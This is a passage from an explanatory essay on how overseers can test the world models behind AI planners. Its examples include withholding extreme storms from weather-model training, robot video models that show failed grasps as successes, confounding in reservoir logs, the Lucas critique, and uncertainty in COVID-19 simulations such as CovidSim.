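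The researchers chose only storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. They also mention another recent benchmark in which a US physics-based ensemble tracked cyclones better than the AI ensembles it was compared with, though that benchmark used different models, seasons and scores.

The weak winds seem to come largely from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that copies it perfectly will too. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a related Google DeepMind model on ordinary weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its wind forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a physics-based hurricane model that US forecasters use. The team fixed the design before the final tests and, for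 each test year, retrained the model on data through the end of the previous year.

None of these newer results contradicts the withholding test, because the training data still contained strong cyclones. Van Velthoven and colleagues similarly point out that a temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common in another, and a global model trains on both. The evidence so far suggests that learned weather models can predict events that are new to a place if comparable events have happened elsewhere, but there is much less evidence that they can predict events stronger than any of the same kind in their data. Zhang and colleagues advise weather services to keep running both kinds of model.

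One withholding test had a more encouraging result. Tsao and colleagues built StormGen, which generates possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain. They removed the 96 most extreme storm windows from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey, using a rule they had fixed in advance. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its length and its peak intensity. But the researchers had set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so the result shows that it can generate plausible disasters for people to plan against, not that it would have predicted one.

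### Applying the test to a planner

An overseer can test the world model behind any plan in the same way. The first step is to list the conditions the plan would create, which are already in the rollouts. For the reservoir, these might include a record low level in winter, spillway gates that stay open for three days, and 225 mm of rain on ground that is already wet.

For each condition, the overseer looks for the past cases with the most similar causes. Melting snow and a cloudburst can raise a river to the same height, but a model trained only on snowmelt may be poor at predicting how the river responds to a cloudburst.

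The next step is to withhold those nearest cases. Suppose the worst storm on record brought 150 mm of rain, and the plan has to work for 225 mm, or 1.5 times as much. The overseer can have the developer remove every storm above 100 mm, retrain the model, and test it on the storms between 100 and 150 mm. The largest of these are also 1.5 times as large as anything left in the training data. If the model fails, there is no good reason to trust it at 225 mm. A pass is encouraging but not conclusive, because something new might happen above 150 mm, such as water flowing around the dam. A control model trained with the same number of ordinary storms removed is worth the extra computation, and so are several training runs, since a single network can pass or fail by luck.

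If operators opened all the gates only during the largest storms, withholding those storms from training also removes the evidence about what happens when all the gates are open. If the model then fails on those storms, the cause could be either their size or the gates, so the overseer should check what else the training data loses when a class is withheld.

During the test, the overseer should watch for confident answers outside the data. A trustworthy model becomes less certain as the cases become less familiar. The network without strong cyclones didn't, and its 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee agreed with one another and were all wrong. A more useful warning sign is that predictions stop near the most extreme value in the training data, as that network's pressures did. The overseer can look for this before any outcome is known, by giving the model heavier and heavier storms and checking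 whether the predicted flood keeps growing. (Some certificates for plans measure support directly, under assumptions of their own.)

### When the model is too costly to retrain

FourCastNet takes little compute to train by current standards, but each network still took about a week on four high-end graphics processors. The 25 networks together needed roughly 700 processor-days. The overseer probably can't retrain a large commercial model even once.

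Training the finished model further on altered data takes much less computation. Sun and colleagues wanted to know why GraphCast had predicted more than 50 mm of rain for the Dubai storm five days ahead, well above the local record of 33 mm. They suspected that it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So they capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 mm in the data, left the Dubai data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

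This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms in other places. But it is not quite a withholding test, because capping the rain teaches the model something false instead of leaving a gap. The finished model had also already trained on the real storms, so if it had still predicted 50 mm, it might have retained what it learned from them. A failure in this kind of test is therefore more informative than a success.

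The developer can also run the full withholding test on a smaller model with the same design and training method. A failure there is a reason to worry about the large model, but a larger model may generalise differently. The developer could instead test the large model on the most unusual events since its training ended (or, for a language model, since its release), as the weather researchers did with records.

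A trusted physics-based simulator can supply the rare cases. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a simple simulated climate, then compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 runs of the simulator. The AI model got their frequency wrong, even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. It was right about French heatwaves that occur once in 2,000 years, but only because its frequency curve happened to cross the simulator's there, so an overseer who tested only that case would have wrongly approved the model.

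The same AI model still made short forecasts well enough to help find rare cases. The researchers ran 400 copies of the simulator, and at regular intervals they duplicated the runs that the AI model predicted would become hottest and dropped others. This produced realistic heatwaves and accurate estimates of their frequency, even for events that occur once in 50,000 years. An overseer could use such cases to test other models, although such tests would measure only how well a model matches the simulator.

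In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from real storms instead. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. An overseer can check whether the plan would survive this storm, even though there is no real outcome to compare the forecast with.

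## Testing predictions about the effects of actions

A weather model only has to predict what will happen, because nobody's decisions change next week's weather. A planner needs to know what will happen *if it acts*, and a model can be very good at the first kind of prediction and badly wrong about the second. For robots, *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a system that generates plausible futures as a world model only if it also captures how the future changes with the robot's actions.

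### A good forecaster that recommends the wrong action

Suppose an AI has learned from the logs of 1,000 storms at reservoirs much like the operator's. When the weather service phoned to warn of a severe storm, the staff usually released some water before it arrived. The logs record the releases and the overflows, but not the phone calls.

| Storm | Water released first? | Storms | Overflows | Overflow rate |
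|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Severe | No | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Mild | No | 700 | 28 | 4% |

Releasing water halves the risk of overflow in both kinds of storm, but the AI can't tell the two kinds apart. It sees 47 overflows in the 250 storms with a release (18.8%) and 58 in the 750 without one (7.7%), so a release seems to more than double the risk. Statisticians call storm severity a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome.

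The AI's figures are accurate forecasts as long as the staff keep deciding in the old way. New storms will cause overflows at these rates, and an out-of-sample test will show that the AI is well calibrated. But an AI that plans with these figures will never release water. The overflow rate will then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15.2%, about twice what the AI predicted for that choice. Releasing water before every storm would have reduced it to 7.6%.

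Let *a* be the action, *y* an overflow and *s* the severity of the storm. The AI has learned the first of these quantities, and the operator needs the second:

P(y | a) = Σₛ P(y | a, s) P(s | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σₛ P(y | a, s) P(s)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*a*) for setting an action rather than observing that somebody took it. The two sums differ only in how they weight the storms. Severe storms made up 60% of the storms with a release but only 20% of all storms. The AI could calculate the second sum from the logs if they included the phone calls. Otherwise, more logs of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

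### Ways to test an action's effect

A randomised trial breaks the link between an action and the reasons for it. If the operator tosses a coin before each storm to decide whether to release water, severe storms are equally likely to end up in either group, and the difference in overflow rates estimates the effect of the release. With the rates above, the trial would need about 270 storms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three serious storms a year, that would take 180 years at one reservoir, or three years across sixty reservoirs if their storms are independent. Operators also shouldn't randomise when one of the options may well flood a town. Randomising is easiest to defend when the decision margin is small and both options are safe.

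Sometimes administrative schedules determine, effectively at random, when an action is possible. Suppose some of the reservoirs couldn't release water because their gates were out of service for repainting, on dates fixed years earlier. They would overflow in 15.2% of storms, compared with 10.5% when the gates worked and the staff released water before a quarter of storms. Dividing the 4.7-point difference by a quarter gives about 19, so releases prevented an overflow in about 19% of the storms in which the staff used them. This natural experiment makes it possible to estimate the effect from the logs without knowing which storms were severe. It fails if the repainting dates were related to the weather, for example because crews always painted in the dry season.

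In a pilot, the operator might release 2% of the water in a quiet week and compare the river's level with the AI's prediction. This uses little water and tests part of the model directly. But a small release may stay within the river's banks where a large one wouldn't, and a quiet week brings no debris to jam the gates. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) similarly recommends that AI agents practise mostly in a world model when real trials are expensive or risky, with occasional real trials to check the results and improve the model.

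The overseer can also test the world model on past events by giving it a real starting state and the actions somebody took, then comparing its rollout with what happened. These replays are safe and can include actions that went wrong, but they can't cover an action nobody has tried. The recorded actions may also reveal the result. A robot arm that closes its gripper on a piece of fruit and then heads for the bowl probably has the fruit, while one that goes back for another attempt probably missed. A model that receives the whole sequence at once could use the later movements to predict whether the grasp succeeded. A planner's proposed actions don't contain these clues, because the planner chooses them before seeing any results.

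### Failed grasps that look like successes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used replays to test seven models that generate video of what a robot or a human hand will do. In the 335 test recordings, people or robots picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and opened drawers. The recordings that people made last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail. In one case the real gripper missed the fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit.

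The models predicted the robot's motion much more accurately than the motion of the objects it handled. On one robot, the AgiBot G2, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for matching the arm's real position, but only 45.4 for the object's. All the models showed this gap on both robots and on human hands. The arm is easier to predict because the model receives its movements as input. But a planner also needs to know whether the object will move with the arm, which depends on contact and friction.

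Errors also built up over time. The table's overall score averages three measures: whether the predicted outcomes are correct, whether the arm and objects are in the right places, and whether they look right.

| Model (AgiBot G2, human operators) | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording | Outcomes right, first 30 seconds | Outcomes right, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
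| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

Cosmos 3 ranks second over 30 seconds but last over the full recording, so a model that does well in a short test can be the wrong choice for a long plan. GE-Sim 2.0 had the advantage of earlier training on a closely related robot. Its lead over the next best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8 when the test used a less similar robot.

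The usual explanation for the imaginary successes is that the models learn from demonstrations, and people mostly record demonstrations that work. O'Shei (2026) points out in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* that in such data an object almost always moves with the gripper that closes on it. Duan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but about 20% of the recordings they used to adapt the models to the AgiBot robot were failed or clumsy attempts, and the models still made the mistake.

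In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations partway through, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They carried out the altered movements in a simulator or on a real arm to see which ones failed, then trained existing world models further on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, a model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary data gave a high chance of success to 80% of the movements that actually failed. Training on the altered demonstrations reduced this to between 30% and 43% in four separate runs. On a real arm, the number of failures that the model predicted would succeed fell from 27 out of 30 to 10.

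Some of the improvement comes simply from the model predicting failure more often. In the simulated tasks, it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful movements, up from 31%. In another set of tasks, the model was over-optimistic about only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. An overseer who tests a model only on failures would approve one that always predicts failure.

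The model also learned much more from altered demonstrations than from ordinary failures. When Xu and colleagues compared equal numbers of each, the model rated successful movements 0.124 higher than failing ones with altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher with ordinary failures. Confounding is probably the reason again. An ordinary failure may begin from an awkward position, so a model can learn that awkward positions lead to failure and ignore the movement. When the same starting position leads to success with one movement and failure with another, only the movement can explain the difference.

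*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar result. Training on altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator. So the explanation seems largely right, but the data mainly lack examples of different actions from the same starting point, and adding failures doesn't necessarily supply them.

### Ranking robot policies inside a world model

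A robot's policy is the program that turns its camera images into movements. Testing policies on real robots takes hardware and staff, so developers increasingly run policies inside a world model, count the successes, and check whether the policies that succeed most often there also do best in reality.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this for eight policies, comparing predictions from a version of the video generator Veo with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although it underestimated their success rates and each episode lasted only eight seconds. It also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop, a simulated robot did so with a pair of scissors lying on it, and the real robot then did the same with props. Parker described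 this use of a model, to show what could go wrong, as the easier one.

Later studies report even closer agreement. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight policies for 30 seconds at a time and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot results (1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies in a world model designed to represent failures.

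But Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, got very different results from seven world models, some of which had done well elsewhere. Three of them also appear in results that *BWM* (2026) reports from an earlier benchmark, WorldArena. Both benchmarks compare the world models with the same simulator, RoboTwin:

| World model | Correlation in WorldArena | Correlation in WorldFailBench |
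|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.173 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.083 |

The best of the seven models reached a correlation of 0.60 in WorldFailBench. Chance variation doesn't explain the low figures, because two runs of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94. However, the benchmarks used different policies, and WorldFailBench averaged the correlations from 20 separate tasks. WorldArena used five versions of one policy with different levels of ability, which can make ranking easier. Policies, like plans, can be ranked correctly despite larger errors when the gaps between them are wide, but the gap is usually narrow when an overseer compares a plan with a good reference plan.

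The direction of the error varies too. The Veo simulator generally underrated the policies. A model that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while the baseline in *DreamTrue* overrated weak policies by showing failed grasps as successes. An overseer therefore has to measure each world model's bias instead of applying one standard correction to all of them.

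Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether world models predict the effect of changing one thing, which is closer to how a planner uses them. They found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy did much better in one than in the other, and ran the same policies in the world models. In 95% of the comparisons, the world model understated the difference. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points. A planner using any of these models would greatly overestimate how robust its plan is.

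A simulator that has ranked past policies well may not do so for a new kind of policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, note that a simulator can be useful for ranking finished policies but unsafe for optimising new ones. Realistic video can't replace these tests, because it is a poor guide to the quality of decisions.

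### How far ahead a model can rank actions

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far away a goal can be before a world model stops telling good actions from random ones. Like RoboJEPA, the models it tests predict compressed features instead of video. At some point in a successful demonstration, the model compares the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. It scores each sequence by how close its rollout comes to the state the expert reached a given number of steps later. The ranking counts as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

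With five-step rollouts, the ranking was reliable only for goals five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend that range. Replacing the world model with the simulator itself made every prediction perfect, yet success still fell from 92% for goals five steps away to 41% for goals twenty steps away, about the same as the learned model's 40% at twenty steps.

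The planner failed here because of how it scored the rollouts. It ranked first whichever rollout brought the robot closest to the goal within five steps, but a robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal before it can grasp anything. Similarly, an AI that looked only one day ahead and ranked plans by how full they left the reservoir would never release water, however accurately it predicted the level. When the researchers made the rollouts long enough to reach the goal, the ranking was reliable at least twenty steps ahead.

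They also let the model control a simulated robot in 16 tasks:

| How the planner worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, saw only the starting scene | 23% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, saw only the starting scene | 36% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanned after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, replanned, same amount of computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, replanned, six times the computation | 52% |
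| Five-step rollouts, replanned, with an expert's subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The first two rows are the relevant ones for a plan that nobody can correct once it has begun. The ranking test is also lenient, because beating random actions is much easier than beating a sensible reference plan. An overseer can at least check that the rollouts extend to the outcomes that matter, and ask for intermediate goals at which people can compare the predictions with what happened. Alrasheed and colleagues report that finding good intermediate goals without an expert to copy is still an open problem.

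### Scoring projections that depend on a scenario

Governments can't replay an epidemic. In December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began asking several research teams to project the epidemic months ahead under the same sets of assumptions. A typical round had four scenarios, combining two possibilities for one uncertain factor, such as how many people would accept a vaccine, with two for another, such as how easily a new variant would spread.

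A projection for a scenario that never happens can't be shown to be wrong. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton et al., 2023) therefore compared each scenario's assumptions with what later happened, and judged projections only while their assumptions stayed close to reality. Adjusting old climate projections for actual emissions serves the same purpose, but it corrects projections whose assumptions were wrong instead of leaving them out.

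The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants emerged that they hadn't included. During those weeks, the combined projection's ranges for cases, hospital admissions and deaths contained the real figures about as often as they should have. Once the assumptions had failed, the projections were much less reliable. A government using them needed to watch the assumptions as closely as the case numbers. An overseer can do the same with an AI's plan by listing in advance the assumptions whose failure would cancel it.

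This is good evidence about the level of an epidemic in a given scenario, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a decision. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions a week if vaccination is high and 1,500 if it is low. Vaccination turns out to be high, and there are 1,000 admissions. A second model that projected 1,000 and 1,050 would have done equally well, although it implies that high vaccination prevented only a tenth as many admissions. To choose between them, researchers would have to compare places where vaccination differed, and those places may differ in other ways that affect admissions.

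### When people respond to the plan

A model that correctly predicts the effect of an action can still fail once the action becomes a policy that people expect. People decide what to do partly by anticipating what the government will do, so a new policy can change the patterns of behaviour that the model learned from the past. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

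One of Lucas's examples was the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that for decades people expect inflation of 2%, while actual inflation varies between 0% and 4%. A model fitted to those decades learns that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation (both in percent), which is exactly right for that period. A planner using the model then proposes inflation of 6% and predicts unemployment of 3%. At first the prediction comes true. But workers and firms soon expect 6% inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, so unemployment returns to 5% and the country has higher inflation with no extra jobs.

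Surprise inflation does reduce unemployment in this example, so confounding isn't the problem. A randomised trial of brief surprises would confirm the effect, and so would a pilot that ended before people adjusted. A model tested only on past data or short trials can therefore pass every test and still be wrong about the effects of a permanent policy.

Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions in terms of things that a policy doesn't change, such as their preferences and the available technology. Such models need many assumptions, and preferences may change too. How much the critique matters in practice also depends on the size of the change. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, argue that people may hardly revise their expectations when a policy change resembles those they are used to, so a model fitted on the past can still be useful. Their argument gives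 little reason to trust such a model's predictions about a plan unlike anything people have seen.

The reservoir operator faces a slower version of the problem. If early releases keep the streets dry for twenty years, people will build houses on the low ground by the river. The AI learned from past floods that an overflow costs £100 million, but when a storm comes that is too large for early releases to prevent an overflow, the damage may be £300 million. People may also learn how the AI decides. If it allocates summer water to farms according to last year's use, farmers have a reason to use more this year, and the AI's records of demand will become less and less informative.

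An overseer can check whether the rollouts account for people's responses to a plan by listing the people whose behaviour the plan relies on and asking what each group would gain by changing it. If the plan puts a toll on a bridge and every simulated driver still takes the same route, the world model has left out drivers' response to the toll. The overseer can then ask the AI to simulate the plan again with a quarter of the traffic moved to the next bridge, and see whether the toll is still worth introducing.

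## Errors in the structure of the model

A world model has a structural error if it leaves out a relationship that exists in the world, such as the effect of a toll on drivers' behavior. Fitting the model to more traffic data won't add the missing relationship, because fitting only adjusts the parameters the model already has. It shifts those parameters to compensate for the missing effect, so the model matches the recorded data even though its parameter values are wrong.

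### Two epidemics that begin the same way

Suppose a new virus has a basic reproduction number (R₀) of 2.5, meaning that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average while everybody is still susceptible. One model assumes that all people are equally easy to infect. Once only a share *S* of them remains susceptible, each case infects 2.5 × *S* others, and the epidemic starts to shrink when this number drops below 1. The share of people who must be immune by then is the herd immunity threshold:

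H = 1 − 1/R₀ = 60%

Another model lets susceptibility vary. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, work out the case where it follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that can't be negative. Its spread is the coefficient of variation *ν*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. With *ν* = 1, the most susceptible fifth of the population has about half of all the susceptibility. The virus tends to reach these people first, so those it hasn't reached are harder to infect than the average person was at the start. Their average susceptibility is *S* to the power *ν*² times the original value. Each case therefore infects R₀ × *S*^(1+ν²) others, and the threshold is

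H = 1 − (1/R₀)^(1/(1+ν²)) = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 37%

| Share of people already infected | New infections per case, equal susceptibility | New infections per case, varying susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.48 | 2.45 |
| 5% | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 37% | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the first weeks, the models' predictions differ by far less than the error in any count of cases. Later data may not distinguish the models either. Suppose that 20% of people have caught the virus, mild restrictions are in force, and each case infects 1.6 others. The model with varying susceptibility fits these figures if the restrictions do nothing, and the other model fits them if the restrictions have cut transmission by a fifth. If a government lifts the restrictions, the first model predicts no change, while the second predicts that each case will infect 2 people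 instead of 1.6. Montalbán and colleagues suggest that neglecting variation may be why epidemic models have tended to overestimate the effect of control measures.

Whether the error matters depends on the plan. If the government vaccinates people at random, the vaccine doesn't reach the most susceptible first, and both models give a threshold of 60%. If people differ in how many contacts they have, rather than in how easily they catch the virus, the threshold for natural infection is lower still, at about 26%, because people with many contacts also infect more people.

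Measuring the variation directly would help, but Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) call this almost impossible in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*. Some models fitted to the early COVID-19 epidemic put the threshold at only 10–20%, according to *COVID-19*, a review that argued against lockdowns. Later waves took infections far past that level. Both formulas also assume that the virus stays the same and that infection gives lasting immunity, and the later waves violated both assumptions. *Emulation of epidemics via Bluetooth-based virtual safe virus spread* gives an estimated R₀ of 5.1 for the Delta variant, which raises the thresholds to about 80% and 56%. The Omicron variant then reinfected many people. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* had warned in August 2020 that nobody yet knew how long or how well infection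 protected people. Because the virus, people's immunity and their behaviour all changed, the later waves don't show which formula was closer for the original virus.

### The CovidSim code

In March 2020, Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim, adapted from an influenza model, to advise the British government. The resulting paper, Report 9, suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government took no measures. Many people cited it as a main reason for the lockdown that followed.

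Imperial did not publish the code immediately, and one worry was that it might contain mistakes. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge found that a new, public version reproduced the report's main findings, and CODECHECK (2020), a scheme for independent checks of research software, issued a certificate. This was verification, and the university noted that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

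In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) also reproduced the original results exactly, but only on one cloud computing service. They then tested how much the predictions depended on inputs that nobody knew precisely. The code had 940 parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of these a range of plausible values and ran CovidSim about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

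In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average of the new runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. The researchers measured how much the model magnified uncertainty by dividing the average relative spread of the output by that of the inputs. The ratio was 0.61/0.195, or about 3, in the stricter scenario and about 2 in the looser one.

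Even these wide ranges didn't capture the recorded deaths well in either scenario. Edeling and colleagues inferred that the epidemic started earlier than Report 9 assumed. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that CovidSim would have forecast the deaths well with a higher initial R₀. Either change makes the simulated epidemic grow sooner, but the good fit with a higher R₀ was found only after the deaths were known.

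The study varied CovidSim's inputs but not its structure. The resulting output ranges don't account for processes missing from the code, so an overseer who treated them as the full uncertainty would be too confident.

Report 9 could still have been good enough for its main purpose, which was to argue that doing nothing would be disastrous and that the country needed several measures at once. It didn't claim to predict the death count of the coming months. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000 deaths, still far below half a million, so the decision margin was wide. But the simulations covered only about 800 days, and what happens after a lockdown depends on how many people are immune by then. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) found that differences in age and social activity could lower the herd immunity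 threshold to about 40%. They also found that very strict measures would prevent herd immunity, so infections would resurge if the measures ended too quickly. Structural errors were therefore much less likely to undermine the case for acting at once than any particular plan for reopening.

### Looking for structural errors

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a prediction depends on. One common measure, the Sobol index, is the share of the output's variation that comes from varying one input by itself. In CovidSim, three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. They were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before sick people isolate, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. An overseer would want better data on these first.

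This analysis can vary only what the model contains, but modellers can sometimes turn a doubt about structure into a parameter. For example, the equal-susceptibility model is the other model with *ν* set to zero. Varying R₀ from 2.4 to 2.6 in the equal-susceptibility model moves the threshold from 58% to 62%, while varying *ν* from 0 to 1 moves it from 60% to 37%. The assumption of equal susceptibility therefore affects the threshold about seven times as much as the change in R₀ does.

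If no adjustable parameter controls the suspect assumption, the developer can remove or replace a component. The reservoir operator might suspect that the AI's simulator treats the ground as equally absorbent all year. The developer could replace that part with one in which wet ground sheds more water, tune the new version to the same records, and run both plans again. Without the new tuning, the comparison would favour the old component, because the other parameters have adjusted to it. If the early release still ranks higher, the operator doesn't need to know which version is right, but if the ranking changes, measurements of soil moisture are worth paying for. This method is limited to alternatives that people have thought of.

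Checking a model's individual processes can reveal errors that don't show up in its totals. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found that several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but very different numbers of infected and immune people. A survey of antibodies in blood samples could have ruled out some of those sets of assumptions, which another month of death counts might not have done.

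Conservation laws provide an easy check of the same kind. If 6 million cubic metres of water flow into the reservoir in a day and 3 million flow out, the stored volume can't rise by 2 million unless the other million has gone somewhere. But a model can account for all the water and still be wrong, for example if it counts a leak through the rock as evaporation. The overestimated evaporation and the missing leak cancel out only until a plan affects them differently. Lowering the reservoir, for instance, would reduce the pressure that drives the leak. Only a separate measurement of evaporation or seepage would reveal the mistake.

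### The discrepancy term

Modellers can also leave room for error in the equations. In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating each observation as the sum of a model prediction, a systematic discrepancy and random noise:

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here *x* stands for the conditions, such as the amount of rain, and *θ* for the parameters. The discrepancy *δ(x)* is the error that remains even with the best parameter values. Its form is unknown, so modellers usually represent it with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that takes similar values under similar conditions. They estimate the parameters and the discrepancy together. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the errors left after fitting follow a smooth pattern instead of looking like noise.

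When a model is fitted without a discrepancy term, its parameter estimates shift to compensate for errors in its structure. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) demonstrates this with a model of blood flow. The researchers generated artificial data from a three-parameter model of the arteries and fitted a simpler, two-parameter model to them. The further the true model departed from the simple one, the worse the estimate of the arteries' resistance became. The simple model also overestimated the measurement noise. When the researchers added a discrepancy term, the estimated ranges contained the true values.

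Those ranges can be wide. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that sharing information among simulated patients about the discrepancy narrowed the ranges by about a third for one parameter and nearly half for the other. Operators of similar reservoirs could pool their records in the same way if their models go wrong for the same reasons.

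The data can't always separate the discrepancy from the parameters. If the river is 10 metres high, the model might account for 9 metres and the discrepancy for 1, or the model for 8 and the discrepancy for 2. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes the Kennedy and O'Hagan model as unidentifiable for this reason. Modellers need outside knowledge to choose between such splits, such as the fact that the discrepancy must be zero when no rain falls.

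Extrapolation is a more serious problem for an overseer. Suppose the AI's model predicts that the river rises 1 cm for every millimetre of rain, but it actually rises 2 cm for every millimetre above 100, because the ground is then saturated. If the worst storm on record brought 120 mm, the largest observed discrepancy is 20 cm. At 225 mm, the true discrepancy is 125 cm. A standard Gaussian process fitted to the discrepancies returns towards its prior mean, often zero, far from any data, and it bases its margin of error on the size of past discrepancies. It would probably give a small correction with an error margin of a few tens of centimetres, and a town relying on that estimate would flood.

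A discrepancy term can correct predictions for plans that resemble past cases, but for a new kind of plan it mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions. Deriving the term from similar models doesn't help if they share the fault. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier 2021) quotes the philosopher Roman Frigg and two co-authors, who compare this to correcting Newtonian predictions of Mercury's orbit with a term derived from other Newtonian models.

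### Whether slight errors ruin forecasts

So far the structural errors have been large enough to name. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that in nonlinear systems, where effects aren't proportional to their causes, even a tiny one can make probability forecasts worse than useless. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A student predicts next week's value with the equation on the first line, but the pond actually follows the one on the second:

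r′ = 4r(1 − r)

r′ = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

After one week, the two results never differ by more than 0.005. The exact number of fish is unknown, so the forecast starts from 1,024 slightly different values and follows each one forward. For two to four weeks, the resulting probabilities are close to those from the true equation. By week eight the two sets of probabilities hardly overlap, and the student gives almost no probability to the values that are likely under the true equation. They diverge because this equation roughly doubles a small gap every week, on average. At that rate, a gap of 0.005 becomes 0.08 in four weeks and would exceed the whole range from 0 to 1 in eight. When the researchers repeated the exercise from 2,048 starting points, the student's week-eight forecast agreed with the true one in only about a quarter of cases.

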